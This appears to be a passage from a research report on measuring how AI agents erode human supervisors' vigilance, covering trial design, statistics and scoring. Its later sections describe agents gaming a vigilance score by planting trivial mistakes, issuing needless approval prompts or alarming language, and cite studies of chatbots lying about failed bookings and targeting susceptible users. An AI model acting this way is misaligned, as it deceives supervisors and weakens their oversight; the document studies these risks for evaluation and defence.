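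The proposal about style and fatigue is the most interesting for scoring agents, because an evaluator would look for a change in the agent that accompanies a change in the supervisor. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the evaluator would need an independent measure of fatigue. The heart and breathing data from the programming experiment give little reason to think those measures would work. Time since the last break might work instead. But people tend to do different work late in the day, and an agent may write differently about different work, so the evaluator would have to give the agent the same tasks early and late in the day.

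Audits are slow, but they cover errors the agent really made, so they are a good way to check whether seeded errors are realistic. If an auditor finds that a supervisor caught nearly every seeded error but let through many real ones, the seeded errors are too easy or too recognizable. The auditor can also miss errors.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Airports already judge screeners by their scores on fictional threats. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months of their data, reaching that reliability took 324 fictional threats, and 82% of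 screeners had seen fewer.

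## How to design the test and report the score

To find out whether an agent makes people less vigilant, an evaluator has to compare supervisors who are alike except for the agent they use, and random assignment is the best way to do this. The evaluator recruits people who do the kind of work the agent is meant for, then randomly gives each of them either the agent being tested, X, or a reference agent. If people can see how much their colleagues check, assigning whole teams to the same agent is safer, because people may copy one another, as in Biswas's simulation.

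Before using either agent, everyone reviews a batch of outputs that contains a few seeded errors. They then work with their assigned agent long enough to form habits, perhaps two weeks, and review a second batch. Most outputs in each batch should be correct, so the evaluator can also measure false alarms. The second batch needs new errors because people would remember the old ones. Half of each group should get the batches in the opposite order, because a harder second batch could otherwise push both groups' catch rates so low that a difference between them would be hard to detect.

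Both groups also have to judge the same work, or differences in the work will affect their scores. This happened in the closest published experiment. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students built a small web game, answered questions about their own code, and then added features with only the chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent understood their code much less well but did better at adding features. That advantage reversed once the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first version. The agent had given its users better code to start from, so the raw scores on the last task reflected both the quality of that code and the student's ability to work on it.

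An evaluator who uses the same faults for every agent must still choose how to present them. If each agent writes its own report on the faulty work, an agent that admits its doubts will help its supervisors catch the fault, while a polished report may hide it. If every fault comes with the same plain report, the test measures only the lasting change in the supervisor's vigilance. The evaluator could present half of the faults each way, since both effects matter to people who use the agent.

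Both groups should have the same approval screen, permission settings, tasks and deadlines, and the evaluator should hide the agents' names, because a product's reputation could affect how closely people check it. The number of approval prompts should be allowed to vary, because how often an agent asks is part of its behavior. If X is faster, giving both groups the same number of tasks leaves X's supervisors with time to spare, whereas an employer would probably give them more to do. A second trial in which both groups work the same hours would show whether this difference in workload affects their vigilance.

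Nobody should try to restore supervisors' vigilance during the trial. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. These measures are sensible at work, but in a trial they would reverse the loss the evaluator is trying to measure.

After the second batch, both groups should supervise the same third agent on an unfamiliar task, again with seeded errors. If X's former supervisors catch fewer of these errors than the other group, they have carried over a habit of being less vigilant.

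To compare results from different trials, evaluators need a reference agent that will remain available for years. Companies withdraw models quite quickly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their experiment in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), but Anthropic had already retired it. An open-weight model would be a safer choice because anyone can keep a copy.

### Why one person cannot simply try both agents

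It would be cheaper to have each person use X for two weeks and the reference for two weeks. Each supervisor would then serve as their own comparison, so differences in skill and temperament would cancel out. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of design. It had 45 programmers work both with and without AI, and assumed that the order of tasks hardly affects experts.

That assumption is much riskier for vigilance, because a habit formed with one agent can persist with the next. Suppose supervisors catch 56% of errors with the reference if they have never used X, and 45% with X regardless of which agent they used first. Half of them use X first and half use the reference first. If the habit formed with X persists completely, those who switch from X to the reference still catch 45%. The reference then averages 50.5%, so the test shows a difference of 5.5 points when the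 true difference is 11.

Varying the order of the two agents doesn't solve this, because the habit passes from X to the reference and not the other way. It cancels out practice and tiredness, which affect both agents' scores about equally. A break between the two periods might let the habit fade, but nobody knows how long it would have to be. People would also know by the second period that some errors were planted.

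### Calculating the effect

Suppose the trial produces these invented results.

| | Agent X | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate before | 60% | 58% |
| Catch rate after | 45% | 54% |
| Change | −15 points | −4 points |

The vigilance effect is the difference between the two changes:

(45 − 60) − (54 − 58) = −11 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as boredom or growing familiarity with the tests. But the reference agent may itself have caused part of the reference group's four-point fall. The result therefore means that X lowers vigilance by 11 points more than the reference does, and a different reference would give a different number.

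Some of the fall in vigilance may also be warranted if X makes fewer errors than the reference. Dissanayake and colleagues reject constant vigilance as a goal because reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

The signal detection rule for the best threshold gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall is warranted. Suppose the reference gets 4% of its outputs wrong and X gets 3% wrong. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 24 to 1 with the reference and by about 32 to 1 with X, so the best likelihood ratio is about 1.35 times as high for X. The threshold should therefore rise by ln(1.35)/d′, which is 0.15 standard deviations if d′ is 2. X's supervisors would have caught 56% of errors if they had changed only as much as the reference group did, and the higher threshold would lower this to 50%. About six of the 11 points are therefore warranted, and the other five are not.

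The answer depends heavily on X's error rate. If X gets only 2% wrong, the same calculation gives a warranted catch rate of 42%, so supervisors who catch 45% are checking slightly more than they need to. The calculation also assumes that the reference group's threshold was right. If those supervisors were already objecting too rarely, X's lower error rate justifies less of the fall in the catch rate, or none of it.

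Even the unwarranted part of the loss of vigilance may do less damage than it seems to. With a 3% error rate and a 45% catch rate, 1.65 errors per 100 outputs get past X's supervisors, compared with 1.84 for the reference. If X's supervisors had kept catching 56%, only 1.32 would have got past them. X is still the better agent on this measure, but the loss of vigilance has removed almost two-thirds of its advantage.

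### How many supervisors the test needs

Each supervisor sees only one seeded error, and one result per person provides very little information, so the groups have to be large. The table gives the number of supervisors needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in final catch rates at the 5% significance level.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Supervisors per group |
|---|---|
| 17% and 5% | About 105 |
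| 60% and 49% | About 320 |
| 17% and 12% | About 780 |

Anthropic found the 17% rate early in its testers' sessions and the 5% rate late in them. It had 1,053 testers, enough for ten groups of 105, but it described no comparison between agents. The difference between two agents would probably be smaller than the difference between the start and end of a long session, so groups of 105 are likely to be too small.

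These numbers apply only to a comparison of final catch rates. Subtracting each person's earlier result adds the noise of a second test. If each person is tested on one error before and one after, and the two results are uncorrelated, the trial needs about 635 people per group to detect an effect of 11 points. Subtraction makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation is above 0.5. Random assignment already makes the groups comparable on average, so it is better to adjust the final result statistically for the earlier one. This reduces the required number of people by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 320 per group to 240.

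Planting more errors per person helps more. If a person's results on any two errors have a correlation of 0.2, planting ten errors each would reduce the requirement from 320 people per group to about 90. The errors should appear over days of ordinary work, because ten in one afternoon would put people on guard.

Waiting for an agent's own errors would take far longer. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives an example from testing automated graders. If an ordinary sample of 100 outputs contains two defects, missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 deliberately selected defects, missing one would change it by 2.5.

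### Three ways to report the result

An evaluator could report the vigilance effect separately in a profile, set a minimum for it, or add it to task success with some weight. A weighted sum is the most convenient option for a leaderboard, but the hardest to defend. If agent X succeeds at 97% of tasks and has a vigilance effect of −11, while agent Y succeeds at 94% and has an effect of −2, the choice of weight determines which agent ranks higher.

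| Weight on each point of vigilance effect | X's score | Y's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 94 | X |
| 0.25 | 94.25 | 93.5 | X |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 93 | Y |
| 1 | 86 | 92 | Y |

The ranking reverses at a weight of one-third, and the results don't establish which side of one-third is right. One way to choose a weight is to count the errors that escape. For X, a one-point drop in its supervisors' catch rate lets 0.03 more errors escape per 100 outputs, while a one-point drop in task success lets about 0.55 more escape. By this standard, the weight should be about 0.05 for X and about 0.13 for Y, which makes more errors for its supervisors to miss, so no fixed weight suits both agents. A weight of 0.5 would put Y first even though 2.76 errors per 100 outputs escape from Y and only 1.65 from X.

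A minimum score stops a high success rate from making up for dangerous supervision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat safety similarly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They score agents on 12 metrics but leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average. They suggest that an organization could require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot into production.

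A minimum catch rate for all errors would be unfair to a very accurate agent whose supervisors have good reason to check little. It makes more sense for actions that people should always check, however rarely the agent gets them wrong, such as deleting live data. Even then, applying it takes enough data. Suppose the minimum is 50% and each agent is tested with 320 seeded errors, one per supervisor. Supervisors catch 54% of the errors with Y and 45% with X. The 95% confidence intervals are about 48.5% to 59.5% for Y and 39.5% to 50.5% for X. Both include 50%, so neither agent has clearly passed or failed.

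Reporting the vigilance effect on a separate line of an agent's profile loses the least information. The line could give the catch and false-alarm rates before and after exposure to the agent, the vigilance effect with its confidence interval, the reference agent, the length of exposure, and an estimate of how much of the change was warranted. A hospital and a game studio could then weigh the same figures differently. But busy buyers may look only at task success, which is a good reason to combine the profile with a minimum standard for irreversible actions.

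### What existing evaluations measure

No published agent evaluation appears to report a vigilance effect. Several come close to part of it.

Some evaluations involve people but do not measure their vigilance. *CentaurEval* uses programming problems designed so that neither a person nor an AI can easily solve them alone. The AI models passed 0.67% of them, people passed 18.89%, and people working with AI passed 31.11%. The joint pass rate reflects any checking the programmers did, but it does not show how much they checked or whether they checked less over time. Balepur and colleagues measured understanding, which a supervisor needs to recognize many errors, but a supervisor who understands the code may still not check it.

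*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of agent designs with real users. It compared versions of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, across 15,000 users and asked them for a rating out of five after each stretch of work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task. This is good evidence that benchmarks miss things that users notice. But users can't mark an agent down for errors they haven't noticed, so an agent that makes its supervisors less vigilant might earn better ratings.

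Other evaluations score the agent's conduct but don't measure the supervisor's response. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbot models on six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation. One AI model wrote the users' messages and another scored the replies. The 468 human participants only rated replies. The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%, though four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%. A good question might make a supervisor think harder, or it might suggest that the agent has the task under control. The benchmark cannot distinguish these effects, and it cannot measure habituation because each test ends after one reply.

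The 12 metrics from Rabanser and colleagues likewise describe only the agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents working alone need higher reliability than assistants, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect. This relies on the reviewer to catch errors but doesn't measure how well the reviewer does so. *AgentMonBench*, the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent did not show its user. Better monitoring could help a supervisor, but the benchmark scores only the monitoring software.

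Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose a measure that does include the person's judgment. They define an agent's verifiability as the expected agreement between a user's verdicts on its outputs and the truth, measured by a metric such as accuracy. This would be useful, but accuracy can rise as vigilance falls, as it did for the supervisor in the earlier example who came to object less readily. The definition also doesn't compare the user's judgment before and after working with the agent.

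### Simulated supervisors

Using an AI model as the supervisor would cost much less than hiring hundreds of people, and the trial could be repeated for every new agent. Developers already test agents with simulated users. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into 109 tasks, with a simulated user who gives feedback as the agent works. Stronger agents needed fewer corrections, which the paper interprets as a better experience for the user. With real people, fewer corrections could also mean that they had stopped checking the agent's work.

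Simulated and real users can produce quite different results. Seshadri and colleagues gave both the same customer-service tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer.

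Some of this gap is probably due to chance. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in only five simulated runs, and a task that fails all five will tend to do better on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer. The overall success rates were fairly close, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated customers (the 50% results from choosing equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level). The simulation was therefore better at estimating average success than at predicting which tasks would fail. The participants also acted as customers, and nobody asked them to look for an agent's errors.

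For vigilance, the main concern is whether a simulated supervisor approves bad work as readily as a person does. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether four existing sets of measures for judging simulators would detect excessive approval and other flaws. They altered simulated users in ten ways, such as telling them to accept broken work or to favor one agent, and checked whether the altered versions scored lower. The best sets detected six of the ten problems, and none detected favoritism. Even the most successful measure in one set, VISTA, nearly always rated a group of simulated users who accepted broken work above a normal group.

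Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten problems, but the ones that compare whole groups with real users did no better than chance at picking out a group in which half the simulated users had instructions to accept broken work. So a simulation could be wrong about whether half of an agent's supervisors stopped checking and still look realistic on those measures.

A more basic problem is that there is no reason to expect a simulated supervisor's vigilance to fall through boredom or familiarity with an agent unless the model is instructed to simulate this. The evaluator then has to decide how fast vigilance should fall, as Turan did for the tiring reviewer, and that decision determines the result. Simulated supervisors are still useful for rehearsing a trial, for instance to confirm that a careful reader could find each seeded error.

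### Making human trials affordable

At $60 an hour per programmer, a half-day session with 640 programmers would cost $153,600, and a two-week trial with 180 programmers and ten seeded errors per programmer would cost $864,000. Both sums are large for an academic group but small for a company about to give an agent to thousands of engineers.

An employer can run the test for much less, because it already pays its engineers to supervise agents. It could randomly assign teams to two agents it was already considering and plant harmless errors in their ordinary work. This would also address a complaint by Dhanorkar and colleagues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. Real work has more distractions and real consequences, and the test could run long enough to show whether vigilance recovers overnight or after a weekend.

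Statistical methods can reduce the number of seeded errors a test needs. Chen and colleagues had ratings for only about 5% of the interactions in their study, so they trained a model to predict the missing ones and used the real ratings to correct its bias. Their confidence intervals were nearly 40% narrower than those of a standard comparison, equivalent to having almost three times as many ratings. An evaluator could similarly plant errors in a random sample of sessions and use the logs of the other sessions to predict whether the supervisor would have caught one. The predictions would have to use only what happened before the point where an error would appear, because finding an error changes what people do next.

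How much this saves depends on how closely the predictions correlate with the real results. A correlation of about 0.8 would narrow an interval by 40%, but a correlation of 0.3 would narrow it by less than 5%. Even review time, the most promising passive signal, may partly result from catching errors, so for now the method would probably save little.

Recorded sessions are an even cheaper source of evidence. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding sessions to study how agents fail and how users respond. Testers could use such records to help choose which agents to test and what kinds of error to plant. The records cannot replace random assignment, because users choose their own agents, and they cannot reveal errors that everyone missed.

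Developers also release new versions faster than anyone could run long trials. It may be more practical to test individual features of agents, such as how often they ask for approval or whether they flag their doubts, and then score each new version on the features that changed vigilance. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomized trials of this kind for the behaviors in their benchmark. A feature's effect on vigilance could weaken as people get used to newer agents, so evaluators would still need to repeat the human trials from time to time.

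## What happens if the score becomes a target

A developer has little reason to influence supervisors if the vigilance score is only used to describe its agent. If buyers use the score to choose between agents, the developer can win sales by raising it. If the developer trains the agent on the score, training rewards any behavior that raises it, including behavior nobody anticipated.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's general version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), AI benchmarks stop being good measures when developers train on data that includes the test items, report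 results selectively, or tune a model to please its raters.

Choosing an agent by its score can mislead even if no developer tries to influence anyone. Suppose ten agents have the same effect on vigilance, and an evaluator tests each with 320 supervisors and one seeded error per supervisor. The highest of the ten catch rates would typically be about four percentage points above the true rate by luck alone.

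Training agents on the score is riskier than using it to select a design. MacDermott (2025) explains why in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, using a test for misaligned AI, and the same arithmetic applies to vigilance. Suppose one in ten of a developer's designs leaves supervisors suitably vigilant, and a test passes 90% of these good designs and 10% of the bad ones. If the developer tries designs at random until one passes, that design has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains each design to pass, and bad designs can easily learn to do so, the chance may be only 10%.

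A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also improve the designs. If training raised the share of good designs from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by only using the test to select designs, even if the test became useless. For example, an agent might learn to raise its vigilance score by reporting its doubts honestly. Whether training helps depends on whether honest ways of raising the score are easier to learn than dishonest ones.

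### Raising the score without making anyone safer

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for task success plus 0.5 times its supervisor's catch rate. The agent makes ten serious errors in 100 tasks, and its supervisor catches two. The agent then learns to add six trivial mistakes that anyone would notice, one of them in a task that had already failed.

| | Before | After adding trivial mistakes |
|---|---|---|
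| Serious errors caught | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Trivial mistakes caught | None made | 6 of 6 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 50% |
| Task success | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reward | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The agent loses 0.05 in task success and gains 0.15 from the higher catch rate, so its reward rises by 0.10. Eight serious errors still go undetected. If the catch rate's weight were below one-sixth, this trick would lower the agent's reward.

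Counting only seeded errors would prevent the agent from raising its score directly through its own mistakes. But those mistakes might still raise it indirectly, since people may catch more faults just after a visible failure. If the supervisor did start catching half of the ten serious errors, only five would escape, which is a real benefit. The agent could achieve the same result by making about six serious errors instead of ten, with no change in the catch rate, but that would earn a reward of only about 1.04, so the agent would gain more by wasting the supervisor's time than by doing better work.

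An agent might also recognize a seeded error because it did not write the faulty code, and then warn the supervisor. It could not warn the supervisor about its own unnoticed errors.

Needless approval prompts would raise any score that counts checks or refusals. In Turan's model, they would also let more dangerous actions through.

Alarming language could raise the catch rate by making supervisors object more readily. An agent that called every action potentially destructive might reverse the change in the earlier example, with its supervisor catching 80% of errors instead of 50% but wrongly rejecting 10% of correct actions instead of 2%. Scoring sensitivity (d′) would give the agent almost no credit for this. Supervisors would probably learn to ignore the warnings, perhaps after the evaluation had ended.

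Models can resort to emotional pressure when given a goal of influencing the user. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as steering the user toward an option or increasing the user's dependence. It tended to choose emotional tactics that weakened the user's autonomy and resistance. The goals were given as instructions, not training rewards, and none was to change the user's vigilance.

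A model trained on people's reactions can learn to manipulate them without being told to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chatbot trained on approval from simulated users. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In another setting, where only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

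The users were simulated and the model is now old, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen with real supervisors. But it shows why an average can be misleading. If an agent frightened 2% of its supervisors into catching 50 percentage points more errors, the average catch rate would rise by only one point.

Other measures can improve without any gain in safety. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new display of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A developer rewarded for faster detection or more confident supervisors would have counted the display as a success.

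### A target that has worked

Medicine has used a detection score as a target for years with little sign of gaming. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's colonoscopy patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors could game it by searching carelessly after finding the first one. Rex knows of only one clear case of this (*Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, 2023), and those doctors did not know that anyone was measuring their rate. They probably stopped after one because American insurers generally paid only for the first polyp removed.

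The average rate in the United States had reached 39% by 2018. In one large study, each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower incidence of cancer after colonoscopy. This association doesn't prove causation, but it suggests that the score still reflected something important after doctors began aiming for it.

The colonoscopy score is hard to fake because a pathologist confirms each adenoma. A score that counted every polyp would be easier to inflate, since doctors could remove harmless ones, much as an agent could add trivial mistakes. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier et al., 2026) recommends combining several measures so that no single one decides the result. Evaluators of agents could do the same with catch rates, false alarms and escaped errors. But vigilance scores need more protection than the colonoscopy score did, because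 an agent can create errors for its supervisor to catch, while a doctor cannot create adenomas to find.

### When selection reveals an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies AI systems that change the people they serve. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what users like or by making users more predictable. An incentive to change users is "hidden" if the system does not act on it, perhaps because training rewards only immediate results. A different training method can lead the system to act on the incentive even if the reward stays the same.

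The researchers demonstrated this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. If it cooperates, it loses 0.5 points in the current round and gains one in the next. Programs trained only on the current round almost never learned to cooperate. They then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, although each program still learned only from the current round.

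An agent trained only on whether its current task succeeds likewise has no incentive to change how vigilant its supervisor will be next week. But if the developer compares versions after a month of use and builds the next release from the one with the best vigilance score, it may select versions that alarm their supervisors. Repeating this selection can work like training on vigilance, even though no version was trained on it.

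Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating programs between copies of the environment, so that another program benefited from each change. The method largely worked in simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. A developer could try the same method by rotating supervisors between versions of an agent.

*MONA* (2025) limits training rewards to the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing from lulling its supervisor now to exploit the reduced vigilance next week, but it could still gain from a single message that makes a bad action look good.

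### Penalizing influence or removing the reward for it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it will change its users. They train a model of users on past behavior, simulate the new recommender's effects, and compare these with "safe shifts", changes that designers have some reason to trust. A safe shift could be no change, or the change that would occur with random recommendations, which roughly represents life without a recommender.

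Carroll and colleagues' training objective adds together how well the recommendations suit users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. In a simulation, an ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on current preferences and 6.33 on all three combined. A recommender trained on the combined objective scored 5.28 on current preferences and 16.05 on all three. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but the score on current preferences fell by about 30%. The gain in the combined score is also less impressive than it looks, because the second recommender was trained to maximize that score.

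A developer could apply this to vigilance by asking three groups to judge the agent's actions: its current supervisors, newcomers, and people who have worked with a reference agent. Suppose 95% of the actions are correct. Newcomers who catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct actions approve 86.5% of all actions. If the agent makes its current supervisors less vigilant, so that these rates fall to 50% and 2%, they approve 95.6%. If the agent is rewarded for their approval alone, its reward rises by 9.1 percentage points without any improvement in its work. If the reward averages all three groups, and the other two still approve 86.5%, it rises by only 3.0 points.

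*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that would reduce that gain to zero. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it. The method calculates an agent's reward as though the delicate part had developed under some default behavior, so the agent cannot increase its reward by changing that part.

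In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the long one earns only 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for 10 points. With the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as though the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent can still take the short path.

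To protect supervisors' vigilance from manipulation, a developer could let only newcomers' judgments count toward the reward. The agent would then gain nothing from making its regular supervisors complacent or alarmed. It could still learn to mislead newcomers within a single message, so their judgments would need checking too.

Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behavior not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. In their recommender simulation, users' preferences drifted even when recommendations were random. Vigilance seems similarly unstable, because people pay less attention to reliable automation even when nothing in its design rewards complacency. The method would remove a reason for agents to lull supervisors, but many supervisors would probably still become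 less vigilant.

A penalty for influence and a reward for alertness can give opposite results. Suppose supervisors of a reference agent catch 54% of errors. The table shows the points that four other agents would receive under each rule.

| Agent's effect | Catch rate | Reward for alertness | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not change vigilance | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| Makes fewer errors, so supervisors rightly check less | 42% | −12 | −12 |
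| Teaches supervisors to recognize real risks | 70% | +16 | −16 |
| Makes everything sound dangerous | 70% | +16 | −16 |

Neither rule distinguishes teaching from scaremongering, and both penalize an agent whose supervisors rightly check less. An evaluator would also need the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how much checking is warranted. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people from having an incentive to keep them the same, and they often prefer the first because it leaves people free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

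Choosing whose judgment should count is also difficult. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change. All eight either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical. For example, relying on a person's original judgment can lock in their original mistakes. If new supervisors trust an agent too much, rewarding it by their original standards gives it little incentive to correct that trust.

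### Protecting the test

Keeping some seeded errors secret would stop developers from training an agent on the exact errors in the test. The secret errors should include new kinds, and evaluators should replace them regularly because each published score reveals a little about the test. But secrecy does not prevent an agent from learning to alarm people, which would raise the catch rate even for errors the agent had never seen.

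Developers could also keep the vigilance score out of training. This removes the most direct way for agents to learn to game it, though repeatedly selecting agents by their scores can still favor those that influence their supervisors. If developers train on user approval, an agent may also still learn to make its work easy to approve, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

One proposal is to audit approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before using them in training. For example, a developer could discard approvals from sessions in which the supervisor missed a deliberately planted error. The agent would not be rewarded for the supervisor's high catch rate, and careless approvals would have less influence on training. But with one planted error per session, a supervisor who catches half of all errors would pass half the time, so many careless approvals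 would remain.

### The people being tested

Scoring an agent's effect on vigilance involves the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. Supervisors can also game the measure. A supervisor whose bonus depends on catching seeded errors might reject anything unusual or ask colleagues what the seeded errors look like.

Comparing agents requires only group averages, so an outside evaluator could withhold individual results from the employer and delete them after the trial. This protection is weaker in a team of five, where a manager may be able to guess who missed an error. The employer may also have its own logs of every approval.

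Seeded errors are deceptive, and asking supervisors for consent makes them less so but also less informative. Rex describes a study that filmed doctors performing colonoscopies, first without their knowledge and then with it. The doctors generally knew how to examine patients well but did not always do so unless they knew someone was watching. A secret test would therefore measure supervisors' ordinary vigilance better than one they knew about.

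A reasonable compromise is to tell supervisors that some errors will be planted over the coming months, without saying when or what kind, and to explain each one afterwards. If everyone in a randomized trial receives the same notice, it should distort the comparison between agents less than it distorts the catch rates. The notice could still hide complacency that supervisors would otherwise show. Consent is also less meaningful when an employer asks for it, so refusing should carry no penalty. People who refuse may be less careful than those who agree, and the results would then not apply to them.

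Supervisors may catch few of an agent's errors because their employer gives them too much to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies agents producing more than people can review as a principal cause of failed oversight. Suppose supervisors with 20 reviews a day catch 55% of errors with agent X and 58% with a reference agent, and with 80 reviews a day they catch 27% and 30%. If someone compared X at a company with the heavier workload to the reference agent at a company with the lighter one, the catch rates would differ by 31 points. They might attribute the whole gap to X, although 28 of those points come from the workload and only three from the agent.

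Training is also the employer's responsibility. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organization that decides how much to spend on its staff's skills while software checks the work. When the software is better, the organization spends less on practice and training. Detection while the software works rises from 86.8% to 99.3%, but detection when it first stops working falls from 75.0% to 21.5%. These figures come from a model, but they illustrate how a better tool can leave people less prepared because their employer spends less on training them.

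Evaluators can limit misplaced blame by testing each agent at several workloads and publishing the workload and training alongside the score. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review and not letting anyone who benefits from the work's approval supervise it. Evaluators can impose such conditions during a trial but cannot make employers keep them afterwards.
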